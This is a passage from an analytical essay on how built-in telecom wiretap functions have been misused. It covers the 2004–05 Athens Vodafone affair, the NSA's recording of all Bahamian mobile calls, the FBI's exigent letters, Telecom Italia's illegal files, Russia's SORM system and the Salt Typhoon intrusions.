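The 2007 study left the culprit's identity open. Intracom Telecom, a Greek company, had written much of the AXE software under contract for fifteen years, so the necessary expertise was available in Athens. One of the compromised exchanges stood on Intracom's main campus. A sidebar sets out two theories. In one, Intracom tapped the phones to protect its business with the state after a change of government. In the other, American spies did it because they feared a terrorist attack on the Olympics. The presence of Arabs and members of anti-authoritarian groups among the targets doesn't help to decide between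 the theories, because they would be genuine targets in the American theory and decoys in the Intracom one.

The best evidence for American involvement concerns the shadow phones. They used four antennas in central Athens, in an area that includes the US embassy and many other buildings. According to an investigation by the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, republished by Neos Kosmos, ADAE found in 2011 that four of the phones came from one shop in Piraeus, and that at least one was later used with a SIM card registered to the embassy. The Intercept, which worked with Kathimerini, instead reports that a SIM card from a shadow phone was placed in an embassy phone. Both accounts link the phones to the embassy, and The Intercept adds that investigators traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy.

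According to Kathimerini, the shop's manager testified that the buyer was the wife of William George Basil, a CIA officer working under diplomatic cover at the embassy. In February 2015 a Greek magistrate issued an arrest warrant for Basil on charges of espionage and violating communications privacy. Basil had earlier told a lawyer in Athens that he would answer questions, but he dropped the matter after leaks to the press. A cousin says Basil loved Greece too much to have done it.

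*A Death in Athens*, by the journalist James Bamford, goes further, citing an unnamed former senior US intelligence official who says he was involved. In this account, the NSA set up the taps to protect the Olympics, with the Greek government's knowledge and approval, and promised to turn them off afterwards. It did so, but left everything in place and later turned the taps back on without telling the ambassador or the CIA's station chief. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment.

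Classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden support part of this. They show that the NSA planned to send its largest team ever to an Olympics, and that its hackers carried out operations against "Greek communications providers". Bamford also cites a 2012 NSA presentation on exploiting other countries' intercept systems, so the agency would have been familiar with the method. But the passages he quotes from the documents do not name Vodafone or describe the rogue software.

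The claim that the NSA ran this operation therefore depends heavily on one anonymous source, whose story does not entirely match the technical evidence. The source says the Greeks found the operation by triangulating signals, but Ericsson found it by reading dumps, and Prevelakis and Spinellis write that investigators lost their chance to triangulate. Someone recalling events ten years later could easily confuse such details, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the rest of the story.

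American involvement seems likely, mainly because of the phones. The Greek government's consent is much less certain. When Kathimerini put the claim to a former official in the Karamanlis government, he said it made sense and did not surprise him, but he did not confirm it. If the source is right, Greek ministers let a foreign agency tap phones outside Greek law, and the agency then tapped the ministers too. That would be foreign capture by an agency the government had let in, and better protection against outside hackers would have done little to prevent it.

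It is also unclear whether anyone inside Vodafone helped. In 2006 ADAE judged that insiders were "absolutely necessary" at some stages. Prevelakis and Spinellis agree that inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of it and think the intruders could have worked remotely.

### What kind of precedent it is

Critics of built-in wiretaps took up the case at once. Blaze, in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007), and Bellovin, in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), saw it as evidence that interception features in a network invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and proper procedures. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the study had found both severely lacking.

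The case is awkward to use against capability mandates, because no Greek mandate had put the tapping function into service. Officials had discussed lawful interception with the carriers in December 2003 and April 2004, according to Neos Kosmos, but there was still no legal framework when the Athens Olympics began. The decree setting out the procedures took effect on March 10, 2005, two days after Koronias ordered the rogue software removed. Vodafone ordered Ericsson's interception package that October.

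The function was there anyway, presumably because Ericsson developed its switch software for a world market in which many governments required it. Mandates in some countries can therefore create an access point in a country that has no mandate, and legislators considering a mandate at home have little reason to weigh this risk to other countries. A supporter of mandates could fairly reply that a properly enforced Greek mandate would have made Vodafone take charge of a function it was ignoring, but the rogue software's design suggests that buying the IMS would not have been enough.

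A dormant wiretap function carries a particular risk because the carrier does not use it and so has no reason to monitor it. Blaze's 2025 proposal to Congress, that wiretap features be off by default, would not have stopped the intruders in Athens, where the feature was already off. Vodafone had never bought the digital key that activated it, so the intruders patched the software to get around the missing key. A software lock gives little protection against people who can rewrite the software, so it is safer to leave the function out of exchanges that have no lawful use for it.

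People this skilled might have managed without the RES. They controlled the software that set up every call, and could probably have written a program to copy the digital speech. The RES saved them that work. More importantly, it probably helped the operation last longer, because it was the manufacturer's own code and presumably copied calls without disturbing them. The intruders' code was less reliable, and a faulty update led to their discovery. If they had also had to write the part that handled the calls, they would have had more chances to make a mistake that someone noticed.

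The case gives only limited support to the argument in *Going Bright* that a mandated function helps intruders chiefly by hiding the tap. The lawful function would have recorded each tapped number on the exchange's register, so the intruders had to write their own software to avoid that. Calls crossed Vodafone's core network unencrypted, as was normal. End-to-end encryption would have defeated the intruders with or without the RES, but it would also have made lawful taps very difficult.

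Some cheaper defenses might have worked. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest looking for patterns in the call records, because calls to a shadow phone would repeatedly coincide with calls on a target's phone. Carriers already ran this kind of analysis for marketing. They also recommend checking the dumps regularly and monitoring the exchange from a separate computer, so that an intruder who controls the exchange cannot alter the evidence. Vodafone had some defenses, including a transaction log with an alarm, but the intruders disabled them. But nobody had checked the dumps, which held the tapped numbers for months before the text messages failed.

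## Use by agencies and insiders the access was not meant for

Misuse is much easier for people who already have a way in than it was for the intruders in Athens, who had to write their own software to take over Vodafone's wiretap function. In the Bahamas, the NSA used access arranged for drug investigations as cover to record the whole country's mobile calls. At FBI headquarters, phone company employees who should have checked requests for call records stopped doing so. Telecom Italia's own security staff compiled illegal files on people.

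In the Bahamian case, another agency covertly reused the access. In the FBI case, a gatekeeper stopped checking, and in the Telecom Italia case, an insider misused access. Only the Bahamian case definitely involved an arrangement for tapping calls, so the other two are weaker evidence about capability mandates, but they are good evidence about the people who are supposed to guard access.

### Covert reuse in the Bahamas

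In May 2014, The Intercept's *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* described SOMALGET, an NSA system, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It recorded virtually every mobile call made to, from or within the Bahamas and kept the audio for up to a month. Unlike an ordinary tap, it let analysts listen to calls a person had made before anyone suspected them.

The NSA ran SOMALGET in the Bahamas and in a second country, which The Intercept did not name for fear of causing violence. The program processed more than 100 million call events a day across the two countries. A wider program, MYSTIC, collected call records in both countries and in Mexico, Kenya and the Philippines. The NSA used the Bahamas as a test bed, though the country has fewer than 400,000 people and posed almost no threat to the United States.

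Drug enforcement was the cover for this access. When agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) want a tap abroad, they ask the local police to set it up. Many countries, including the Bahamas, have hired contractors to install and maintain the equipment. Bahamian law requires the police commissioner or the minister of national security to authorize each tap in writing and name the target, so nobody could lawfully have approved recording the entire country.

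An internal NSA glossary, published in 2014, describes the Bahamian operation as DEA access under lawful interception. According to the glossary, SOMALGET's overt mission was lawful interception for the DEA, and "Host countries are not aware of NSA's SIGINT [signals intelligence] collection using these systems."

It is less clear how the NSA got from a few drug taps to recording every call. The Intercept infers that the NSA used the access the contractors had developed. The recording took place on the link between the radio towers and the exchanges, which carries all the traffic. A former mobile network engineer told The Intercept that the interception equipment he knew could handle at most 1,000 taps, and he doubted that the NSA was using such ordinary equipment. Lawful interception probably gave a contractor a reason to connect equipment to the network, and the phone company a reason not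 to ask what the equipment did. This is more likely than the NSA simply entering every Bahamian number into the existing wiretap system.

In both countries where the NSA recorded the content of calls, its cover was lawful interception. This suggests the cover was useful, but two countries are too few to prove that the NSA needed it. The NSA might have managed without it. Its description of the wider program, *MYSTIC* (2014), gives a different pretext, commercial services for the phone companies. The operations in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines collected mainly call records. The CIA sponsored the first two, and in the Philippines Australian intelligence had an asset at a phone company.

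The NSA used the recordings partly for the purpose the Bahamas had agreed to. Its analysts looked for drug traffickers and people smugglers, and a 2013 internal presentation describes finding someone who arranged marijuana shipments from Mexico through the US mail. The case still counts as foreign capture, because an agency the Bahamas had not invited was recording everyone. The DEA may have known about the recording. *MYSTIC* lists the DEA among the sponsors of parts of the program, but none of the half-dozen former US law enforcement officials whom The Intercept interviewed had heard of such an operation. Finn Selander, a former DEA agent, said that countries let the DEA in because they don't really regard it as a spy organization.

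Bahamian officials say they did not know either. Two months after the first story, The Intercept reported that it was not at all clear whether anyone in the government or the phone company had known. The Bahamas Telecommunications Company denied being "complicit". Virgil reports in *US 'agrees to stick to law' in use of surveillance* that Tommy Turnquest, a former minister of national security, denied consenting. They would have had reason to deny it either way, but the NSA's own glossary supports their denials.

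The Bahamian government asked Washington for an explanation. In January 2015 the State Department replied orally that the United States would, "going forward", use the lawful authority the two countries had agreed on. The wording suggests past spying but does not admit it. ZIZ Online's *US promises Bahamas only ‘lawful surveillance’* notes that when the foreign minister, Fred Mitchell, read the reply to parliament, he did not mention whether the Americans had confirmed the spying. Virgil adds that the United States had promised a report on the affair the previous June and had still not delivered it.

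The Bahamian rule about naming targets could work only for taps that went through Bahamian officials, not for equipment that recorded calls without anyone requesting a tap. To detect such equipment, a country needs its own engineers who can examine what a contractor has connected to the network. A small country that buys its interception equipment and maintenance from private firms may not have those engineers.

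### The NSA's interest in other countries' taps

The Intercept published NSA slides from 2012, *Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept (LI) Roundtable* (2015), with its 2015 article on the Athens affair. The slides list fourteen "countries of interest", including China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Indonesia, but not Greece or the Bahamas. They also mention about 60 "fingerprints" (patterns for recognizing data from particular interception systems) and name manufacturers such as Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and Utimaco.

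According to one slide, the NSA was developing ways to find patterns in the numbers that foreign agencies were tapping and building a database of information about interception. It also wanted to discover "informal tasking", presumably taps that officials had set up outside the proper procedure. Landau's warning that a foreign service would want to read a country's list of targets was therefore accurate, at least about the NSA's intentions.

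The slides list four methods of access: satellite interception, microwave interception, secret arrangements with companies, and hacking. The first two catch signals in transit. If the NSA obtained foreign taps this way, it only had to recognize the intercepted calls on their way from the carrier to the police, without controlling any access point. One slide includes the question of how to tell tapped traffic from ordinary traffic. Strong encryption on the link between carrier and police would be a fairly cheap defense, but it would not help against hackers who reached the administration function.

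The slides are weak evidence that the NSA succeeded. They do not identify any system that it entered or anything it learned, and much of the text is headings for a discussion. The fingerprints suggest that the NSA had seen traffic from some of these systems, but its analysts could have written others from published standards. The slides show only that the NSA was working on exploiting weaknesses in intercept systems. They do not establish that this was "a common trick for NSA", as The Intercept calls it, though it may have been.

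### Phone company staff inside the FBI

US law bars phone companies from giving customers' records to the government, with some exceptions. In terrorism and espionage cases, the FBI can demand call records with a national security letter. It doesn't need a judge's approval, but a senior official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation, and FBI policy required approval at four levels. A company could also release records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

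After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI's New York office arranged for a phone company's fraud analyst to work there and search the company's records from the office. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) calls the firm Company A because its name is classified. At first the analyst searched only in response to grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors working in the same office could supply quickly. The prosecutors later moved out, and in November 2002 the analyst began accepting "exigent letters", which claimed the matter was urgent and promised a subpoena later. The New York office did send the promised subpoenas.

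The practice spread to FBI headquarters in 2003, when some of the people who had used it moved there. Under contracts signed in 2003 and 2004, three phone companies placed employees in a new Communications Analysis Unit. They shared an open office with FBI staff, had FBI email accounts and attended the unit's meetings and happy hours. One Company A analyst kept an email folder called "TEAM USA". The unit existed to support other parts of the FBI, and FBI policy did not allow it to open national security investigations or sign national security letters.

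| FBI unit's requests without proper process | Number |
|---|---|
| Exigent letters, March 2003 to November 2006 | at least 722 |
| Phone numbers listed in those letters | more than 2,000 |
| Phone numbers in other informal requests | at least 3,500 |
| "Hot numbers" the FBI asked about | about 152 |
| "Hot numbers" on which it received information | about 40 |

The inspector general's first report, in March 2007, counted 739 letters sent between 2003 and 2005, covering about 3,000 phone numbers. The 2010 investigation attributed 722 letters to the unit and 76 to other FBI personnel. It concluded that there were probably more, because the FBI had kept poor records.

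Nearly all the unit's letters claimed that subpoenas had already been sent to a US Attorney's Office. In most cases, nobody had asked for a subpoena. Many of the letters did not concern an emergency. Only 77 gave a date range for the records, so the FBI often received much more than it needed.

The phone companies' employees controlled access to the records, but they sometimes wrote the FBI's request letters themselves and gave them to agents to sign. One analyst at Company A made a desktop shortcut for producing the letters. An agent who signed 139 of them told investigators that he often signed after he already had the records. The companies' employees cared only that legal process of some kind would follow.

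Each side seems to have assumed that the other had checked the law. Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, said a Company A analyst told him that government and company lawyers had approved the letters. He did not ask who the lawyers were. Three agents who together signed 114 letters said that they raised concerns with Rogers and that he told them to continue, although he did not recall this. The inspector general never established who had drafted or approved the first letters.

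Eventually FBI agents often skipped the letters and asked for records by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. In what the unit called "sneak peeks", phone company employees looked up a number and described its records, or invited an agent to read the screen. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) quotes a senior FBI counterterrorism official who compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Company employees still controlled access to the records, unlike in Russia's SORM system, which gives the state direct access, but this made little practical difference.

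Some of the records had nothing to do with terrorism. In three investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI sought reporters' phone records without the required approval from the Attorney General, and it obtained some in two of them. One exigent letter covered reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times. In one of the leak cases, the records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until the inspector general's staff found out how the FBI had obtained them. The inspector general also checked 37 applications to the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance and found five false statements, made under oath, about how the FBI had obtained phone data.

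FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. In 2006, officials tried to cover the earlier requests with eleven "blanket" national security letters, although the law does not allow such letters to be issued retroactively. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

The FBI ended the practice only in response to the inspector general's first report, which Congress had ordered. In 2007 it banned the letters, issued new guidance and began training its staff. It moved the phone company employees out by early 2008, and eventually deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers in the exigent and blanket letters. Fine considered these steps reasonable. He also acknowledged that the unit had worked under great pressure, and that the FBI had used some of the records to assess very serious terrorist threats. One agent told investigators he had feared that something would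 blow up if he did not respond aggressively to requests for phone data.

A safeguard that consists only of a statute can also weaken when government lawyers reinterpret it. While responding to a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that it could have obtained some of the records without legal process or an emergency. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed that companies may voluntarily disclose certain call records in certain circumstances. The FBI had not relied on this argument when it made the requests, and it told Fine that it did not currently intend to use the full power.

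The exigent letters are not evidence that capability mandates lead to misuse. They concerned records the companies already had, and no one used a wiretap function. The FBI got quick access through paid contracts with all three companies, not through CALEA, and could have obtained the same records if Congress had never passed that law. By the definition used here, this was not capture, because there was no access point to capture.

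The case shows how a gatekeeper can fail without anyone bribing or deceiving it. The companies had the right to refuse and a legal duty to protect the records. But their employees worked beside the people whose requests they handled, and the companies earned money from the arrangement. A carrier employee acting as gatekeeper under CALEA would have a clearer reason to refuse an improper request, because a wiretap ordinarily needs a judge's order and a national security letter does not. That safeguard could not be relied on if the employee sat in the agency's office and thought of the agents as teammates.

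### Insiders at Telecom Italia

The evidence for wiretapping in the Telecom Italia affair is poor, although the affair is often called a wiretapping scandal. *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (EDRi, August 2006) reported that a system called Radar could record sensitive information about millions of Italians. That autumn, police arrested Giuliano Tavaroli, the company's former head of security, and 20 others. *Der Ring der Spione*, Matteoni's article in a German weekly, reported that they were accused of listening to the calls of probably tens of thousands of people over more than ten years. By then investigators had found about 30,000 illegal files on individuals.

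The company's former chairman, Marco Tronchetti Provera, denied that it had tapped anyone. Fierce Network reported him as saying that 344 pages of official documents did not contain one line about wiretaps by Telecom Italia. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but later testimony fits his account. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Tavaroli told a court that a Telecom manager, Adamo Bove, had analyzed the "telephone traffic" of Luciano Moggi, a football executive whom the club Inter Milan wanted information about. Analyzing traffic normally requires only stored call records, not a wiretap.

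A Milan court convicted seven people over the files. Blitz Quotidiano reports that Marco Bernardini, a former intelligence officer, received seven and a half years, and that Tavaroli had already accepted four years and two months in a plea bargain. The court awarded €12 million to the people spied on. Tavaroli's team also hacked the detective agency Kroll, according to ANSA's *Kroll case* (2018), so not all its information came from the phone network. The insiders probably used stored records and other sources, not the interception system, though this does not rule out that they also listened to some calls.

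If that is right, the Telecom Italia case has the same limitation as the exigent letters. The company's staff could have misused its call records under any interception law. An access point would also have given them the content of the calls, but there is no good evidence that they used one.

The case is more useful as a warning about who controls access. A company would normally ask its head of security to find out who was misusing its data, but here he was running the operation. It is unclear how much his employers knew. A Milan judge concluded that Telecom and Pirelli, its main shareholder, knew about the operation, yet the court that convicted the seven treated Telecom as one of the victims and awarded it €10 million. Telecom's internal auditors discovered Radar, which suggests that internal checks can work if the people making them do not report to the security department.

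## Russia's SORM system of direct access

Russia's System for Operative Investigative Activities, known by its Russian initials as SORM, lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, start a wiretap from its own building without telling the phone company. The company therefore has no role in guarding its customers against wiretaps, unlike the phone companies in the FBI and Telecom Italia cases, which were responsible for guarding their customers' records and did it badly.

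### How the FSB starts a tap

According to Agentura.ru, a Russian website that covers the security services, SORM consists of equipment on the operator's lines and a control point in an FSB building, where officers listen. The operator pays for the equipment on its lines but may not touch it once it is running. Operators "are denied access to the surveillance boxes", according to *Telecommunications Breakdown* (2019), by the security company UpGuard.

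The European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) describes the technical rules for mobile networks, which the communications ministry issued in 1999 as Order no. 70. The operator gives the FSB's terminal a password, and the terminal changes it so that nobody else can get in. When an officer enters a number, the equipment must be able to start the tap within thirty seconds. The officer can collect everything the target says and sends, or only the call records. Order no. 70 also prohibits the equipment from logging who the targets are or what it has sent to the terminal, whereas the 3GPP standard calls for logging to be on by default.

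Russian law requires a judge's approval to intercept communications. In urgent cases an agency may start without it, but must stop after 48 hours if no judge has approved. The agency keeps the court order, which is classified, and the carrier never sees it. CALEA, by contrast, requires a carrier employee to activate each tap.

For a few months in 2000, the rules contradicted themselves, because one paragraph required operators to ensure that nobody intercepted calls without a court order, but under the next, nobody had to show them the order or tell them about the interception. Pavel Neptunskiy challenged the rules in the Supreme Court. Boudarina (2000) reports in *The Supreme Court of Russian Federation Partially Cancels the Decree on SORM* that he argued neither operators nor supervisors could check whom the services were tapping. The court struck down the second paragraph and the ministry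 repealed it, but in 2006 the ministry wrote that the repeal did not oblige anyone to inform operators or show them an order. Two years later, Moscow's city council discussed a proposal to make agencies show operators a court order when asking for subscriber information. The FSB and the interior ministry answered that orders authorizing interception were secret, and the proposal failed.

### From phone calls to customer databases

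SORM began with telephones in 1995, and by 1998 regulators wanted internet providers to install it too. A 2005 government order required operators to keep databases of subscribers' details, connections and payments for three years and to give the agencies remote access at all times. In 2014 the state mandated a new generation of equipment, SORM-3, which meant refitting networks across the country.

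The Yarovaya laws of 2016 added the content of messages and calls to the data that must be stored. Stored content lets an agency review past communications, as the NSA's recordings did in the Bahamas. The storage periods below come from the Zakharov judgment and UpGuard for operators, The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027* (2025) for online services, and Meduza's *Russia’s surveillance expansion isn’t really about telecoms anymore* for other organizations.

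| Who must store data | Content | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and internet operators | Up to six months | Three years |
| Messaging and other online services | Six months | One year |
| Organizations with their own block of internet addresses | Not on the required list | Three years |

The last row covers large companies, and may also cover banks and universities. In May 2026 the digital ministry published technical rules for connecting them to the FSB. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system* reported that the rules also widened the range of searchable data to include passport details, tax numbers and locations. Meduza initially reported much the same, but then checked older regulations and found that a 2018 order already required operators to send the FSB all of this data. Meduza's correction is more convincing because it identifies the earlier order. SORM is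 therefore gaining access points at more organizations rather than new types of data.

Banks must install SORM by 2027, and a draft order would add freight forwarders. In August 2026 the FSB also sought direct connections to cryptocurrency exchanges and gaming platforms, according to *ФСБ присматривается к геймерам и криптовкладчикам* (Antipov, 2026). Since April 2026 the FSB has been able to demand a free copy of any organization's database that it doesn't already reach through SORM, so being outside SORM gives an organization little protection.

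Much of the content that operators store is probably unreadable. bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system* notes that more than 80 percent of websites now use encryption. But encrypting messages does little to prevent SORM from linking phone numbers, devices, accounts and locations into a profile of each person. Timofei Dubrovskikh, a researcher at the digital rights group RKS Global, told The Record that this profiling is SORM's main value.

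Compliance used to be patchy because fines in the 1990s and 2000s were so low that many operators could afford to ignore SORM (the Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state*). A law of July 2025 set fines of 0.001 to 0.003 percent of annual revenue, with a minimum of 1 million rubles. Companies with revenue below about 33 billion rubles would pay the minimum, which could hurt a local internet provider. The Russian business daily Коммерсантъ has since found more than 100 cases against companies, most of which ended in fines (*За нарушения по реализации СОРМ операторов штрафуют в большинстве случаев*, 2026). The ministry now wants to refuse a license to any operator that has not yet installed SORM, and to revoke licenses for violations without going to court (Кодачигов, *Правовое реагирование*, 2026).

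### Roman Zakharov v. Russia

Roman Zakharov was the editor-in-chief of an aviation magazine and chaired the St Petersburg branch of the Glasnost Defence Foundation, which monitors press freedom. In December 2003 he sued three mobile operators to make them remove the SORM equipment. He lost because he could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone. Almost nobody could have proved it, since Russia never notifies the targets of a tap and the equipment keeps no log.

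The European Court examined the law itself, without requiring proof that anyone had tapped Zakharov's phone. On December 4, 2015, its Grand Chamber held unanimously that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life.

The court described the duty to show the carrier an authorization as an important safeguard, and called a system without it "particularly prone to abuse". It therefore examined the remaining safeguards especially closely and found them inadequate, but it did not rule that direct access is always unlawful.

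Judges were supposed to be the main safeguard. In 2013 they approved 416,045 of 420,242 interception requests under the general surveillance law, or 99 percent. That rate alone is weak evidence of lax review, because an agency might ask only when it has a good case. Notes in which three district courts summarized their own practice are stronger evidence. One court wrote that it never refused a request, and none of the three ever asked the agency for more supporting material. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found the same failure in an individual case, in which Russian judges had not checked whether there was reasonable suspicion against the target.

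Prosecutors were supposed to supervise active taps. But they also approved investigators' requests for taps in criminal cases, and their reports were secret. They could inspect the FSB's counterintelligence taps only if someone complained, and people are unlikely to complain about a tap they do not know about. The court concluded that direct access and the ban on logging together made any supervision incapable of detecting unlawful taps, such as those no judge had approved.

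The Russian government said that every tap had proper judicial authorization, but it submitted no inspection reports or prosecutors' decisions to show that supervision worked. The court ordered the government to pay €40,000 in costs. According to bne IntelliNews, no substantial legal reform followed.

### The evidence of misuse

The judgment is mainly about what Russian law allowed, so it is better evidence of the risk of abuse than of how often abuse occurred, but it does cite some examples. In October 2002 a judge authorized taps on several people for four five-day periods in 2001, all of which had ended about a year or more earlier. The urgent procedure allows only 48 hours. These orders are the clearest evidence that agencies tapped phones first and obtained approval later.

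Zakharov also submitted transcripts of politicians' private calls that had appeared on the internet, and news reports about senior police officers whom investigators suspected of tapping politicians and businessmen in return for bribes from their rivals. Witnesses in the bribery case said that anyone could buy a transcript of someone else's calls from the police. Selling taps would be domestic capture, but the evidence is secondhand, and the court did not specify in its summary whether the officers used SORM. The court nevertheless thought that Zakharov's examples showed arbitrary and abusive surveillance.

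Around 2010, a local court let the FSB tap the phone of Maxim Petlin, an opposition lawmaker in Yekaterinburg, intercept his internet traffic and follow him. *The Kremlin Is All Ears* (Borogan, 2012) reports that the court copied its reasons from the FSB's request. Citizen Lab's *In ex-Soviet states, Russian spy tech still watches you* (2012) reports that the FSB carried out the surveillance through SORM and that the Supreme Court upheld it on November 12, 2012. Petlin had attended rallies where people opposed giving the security services more power, and the court treated these demands as calls for extremism.

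Petlin's party, Yabloko, gives a slightly different account. It claims in *The Supreme Court of the RF adopted a resolution* that the ruling rested only on his work for the party and could apply to any member of the opposition. Yabloko has an interest in reading the ruling broadly, but in all three accounts the grounds were political activity.

Petlin's case is not clearly capture, because the FSB had a court order and Russia's highest court found the surveillance lawful. Anyone who counts only capture would miss it, even though opponents of built-in access fear this sort of use most.

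These are few examples for a system that has run for three decades. Because there are no logs and no notification, the small number of known cases is weak evidence of whether misuse is rare or common.

### What leaked in 2019

In April 2018, an acquaintance sent the Russian programmer Leonid Evdokimov an internet address that showed statistics about other people's traffic. Meduza's *Suspicious sniffers* (2019) reports that he scanned for similar devices and found 30 more on the networks of at least 20 Russian providers. Anyone on the internet could read their data, including customers' phone numbers, email addresses, logins and locations.

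One device in Moscow had logged more than 300,000 sets of coordinates. After Evdokimov removed duplicates and rounded the rest, about 9,000 of the remaining 10,000 were in Sarov, a closed city where Russia does secret nuclear research. He also found the subject lines of emails that contractors for the nuclear center had apparently sent. A foreign intelligence service would have found this information valuable, though there is no evidence that one saw it.

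The devices were probably SORM equipment, but Evdokimov did not prove it. An employee of one provider told him that the device was a standard box from MFI Soft, a large SORM manufacturer. Software at two of the 30 addresses was labeled as MFI Soft's, and the others had similar-looking pages. The company blamed corporate security systems run by the providers' clients. Evdokimov acknowledged that the boxes might have been collecting marketing data, but said he had never heard of a SORM manufacturer making such a product.

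The same employee said nobody had looked more closely because the manufacturer wanted remote access to the box, and operators tended to trust it because the FSB was involved and they associated the FSB with security. Providers began closing the pages in June 2018, after Evdokimov contacted them, but six were still open when he presented his findings in August 2019. Those six closed the day after his talk. Direct access probably made this problem last longer, because an operator that is not allowed to examine a device is less likely to notice that it is leaking.

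In the other exposure of 2019, UpGuard found 1.7 terabytes of files from Nokia and MTS, Russia's largest mobile operator, on a server open to the public. They included diagrams of SORM installations from 2014 to 2016, the locations of equipment in Moscow and at least sixteen other cities, and usernames and passwords for administrative systems. Nokia said an employee had given the files to a third party, who failed to protect them. UpGuard first contacted Nokia on September 9, and the files were offline by September 13. The passwords might have helped someone break in, but UpGuard did not report that anyone used them or that the files included intercepted calls.

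Foreign states that have bought SORM systems may also have given Russia access to their citizens' communications. Recorded Future, a security company, reports that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have raised concerns about back doors in their systems, and that evidence suggests Russian manufacturers kept access to equipment they had sold.

### Design or courts

Petlin's case points to the courts as the cause of abuse. If Russian law had required a carrier employee to check the paperwork before switching on the tap, the employee would have found a valid order and complied. The taps of 2001 point to SORM's design, because a carrier that had to see an order first would not have had one to check until October 2002.

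Russia's design also leaves no one to refuse an improper tap beforehand and no independent record to reveal it later. A state could make these two choices separately. For example, it could give an agency direct access but send tamper-proof logs to an independent inspector, who could find improper taps afterwards.

The human-rights organization Memorial puts more weight on institutions. It distinguishes surveillance that independent organizations can monitor from unregulated surveillance that a government uses to stay in power. The Zakharov judgment similarly contrasts Russia with Germany, where an independent commission could have an illegal tap stopped, and Britain, where a commissioner published annual reports and a tribunal heard complaints from anyone who suspected a tap. But the judgment compares the countries' oversight rather than their equipment, and does not suggest that German or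 British agencies tapped phones without going through the carrier. Properly separating the effects of direct access from those of weak oversight would require a democracy with a system like SORM and inspectors who could examine every tap.

The nearest comparison to SORM is the FBI unit that shared an office with phone company employees, although it obtained call records, not conversations. Misuse occurred there too, even though the unit operated in a democracy. But the requests left enough of a paper trail for an inspector general to expose them, and the FBI then stopped making them. One comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that a missing or weak gatekeeper makes misuse more likely whether or not the government is democratic, and that independent oversight affects how long the misuse lasts.

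From March 2027, Russia will require a form of logging in which operators report security events inside SORM systems, such as someone starting certain programs or changing the equipment's settings (Antipov, 2026, *Даже Большому брату нужен надзиратель. Минцифры усиливает контроль над СОРМ*). This could help expose an intruder or a dishonest engineer. But the reports go to the security services, so they don't give anyone outside a way to check on the FSB.

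## Salt Typhoon and the breach of the FBI's own system, 2024–26

American carriers activate wiretaps themselves, so an intruder deep enough in a carrier's network may be able to reach its wiretap systems. Salt Typhoon, the Chinese state hacking group, reached these systems at some US carriers. In February 2026 the FBI discovered intruders in one of its own networks, which held the results of surveillance.

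### Who the hackers reached

The FBI began investigating in the late spring or early summer of 2024, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the hacking that October. The FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, then confirmed that they were investigating break-ins at telecommunications companies by hackers affiliated with China.

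The hackers had been at work for much longer. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that they breached the carriers over a two-year period. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from thirteen countries issued that August, dates the activity to at least 2021. But the intrusions it covers only partly overlap with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so the hackers may have reached the American carriers later.

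Estimates of the number of victims vary, partly because they count different things. At least nine were US telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. In December 2024 Nextgov reported around 80 providers in the United States and abroad. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports hundreds of companies and also names Viasat, Charter and Windstream. The last figure probably includes firms outside telecommunications, since the advisory also describes intrusions into government, transport, hotel and military networks.

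T-Mobile appears among the victims but seems to have suffered little harm, because its staff noticed the intrusion early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. If this account is right, a carrier that was looking for the hackers had a fair chance of stopping them.

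The advisory links the activity to at least three Chinese companies that supply China's army and its Ministry of State Security. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese cybersecurity company and one individual over the hacks. China has denied running large-scale hacking operations and often accuses US officials of inventing such claims, according to Stars and Stripes. But agencies from thirteen countries signed the advisory, so the United States is not alone in making the attribution.

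### Known flaws and weak passwords

The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods. The advisory describes many of them. The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic within and between networks, and broke in through publicly known flaws. One flaw in Cisco's software let them create administrator accounts without logging in. Another dated from 2018. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days, flaws unknown to the manufacturer. The hackers also exploited routers whose username and password were both "cisco".

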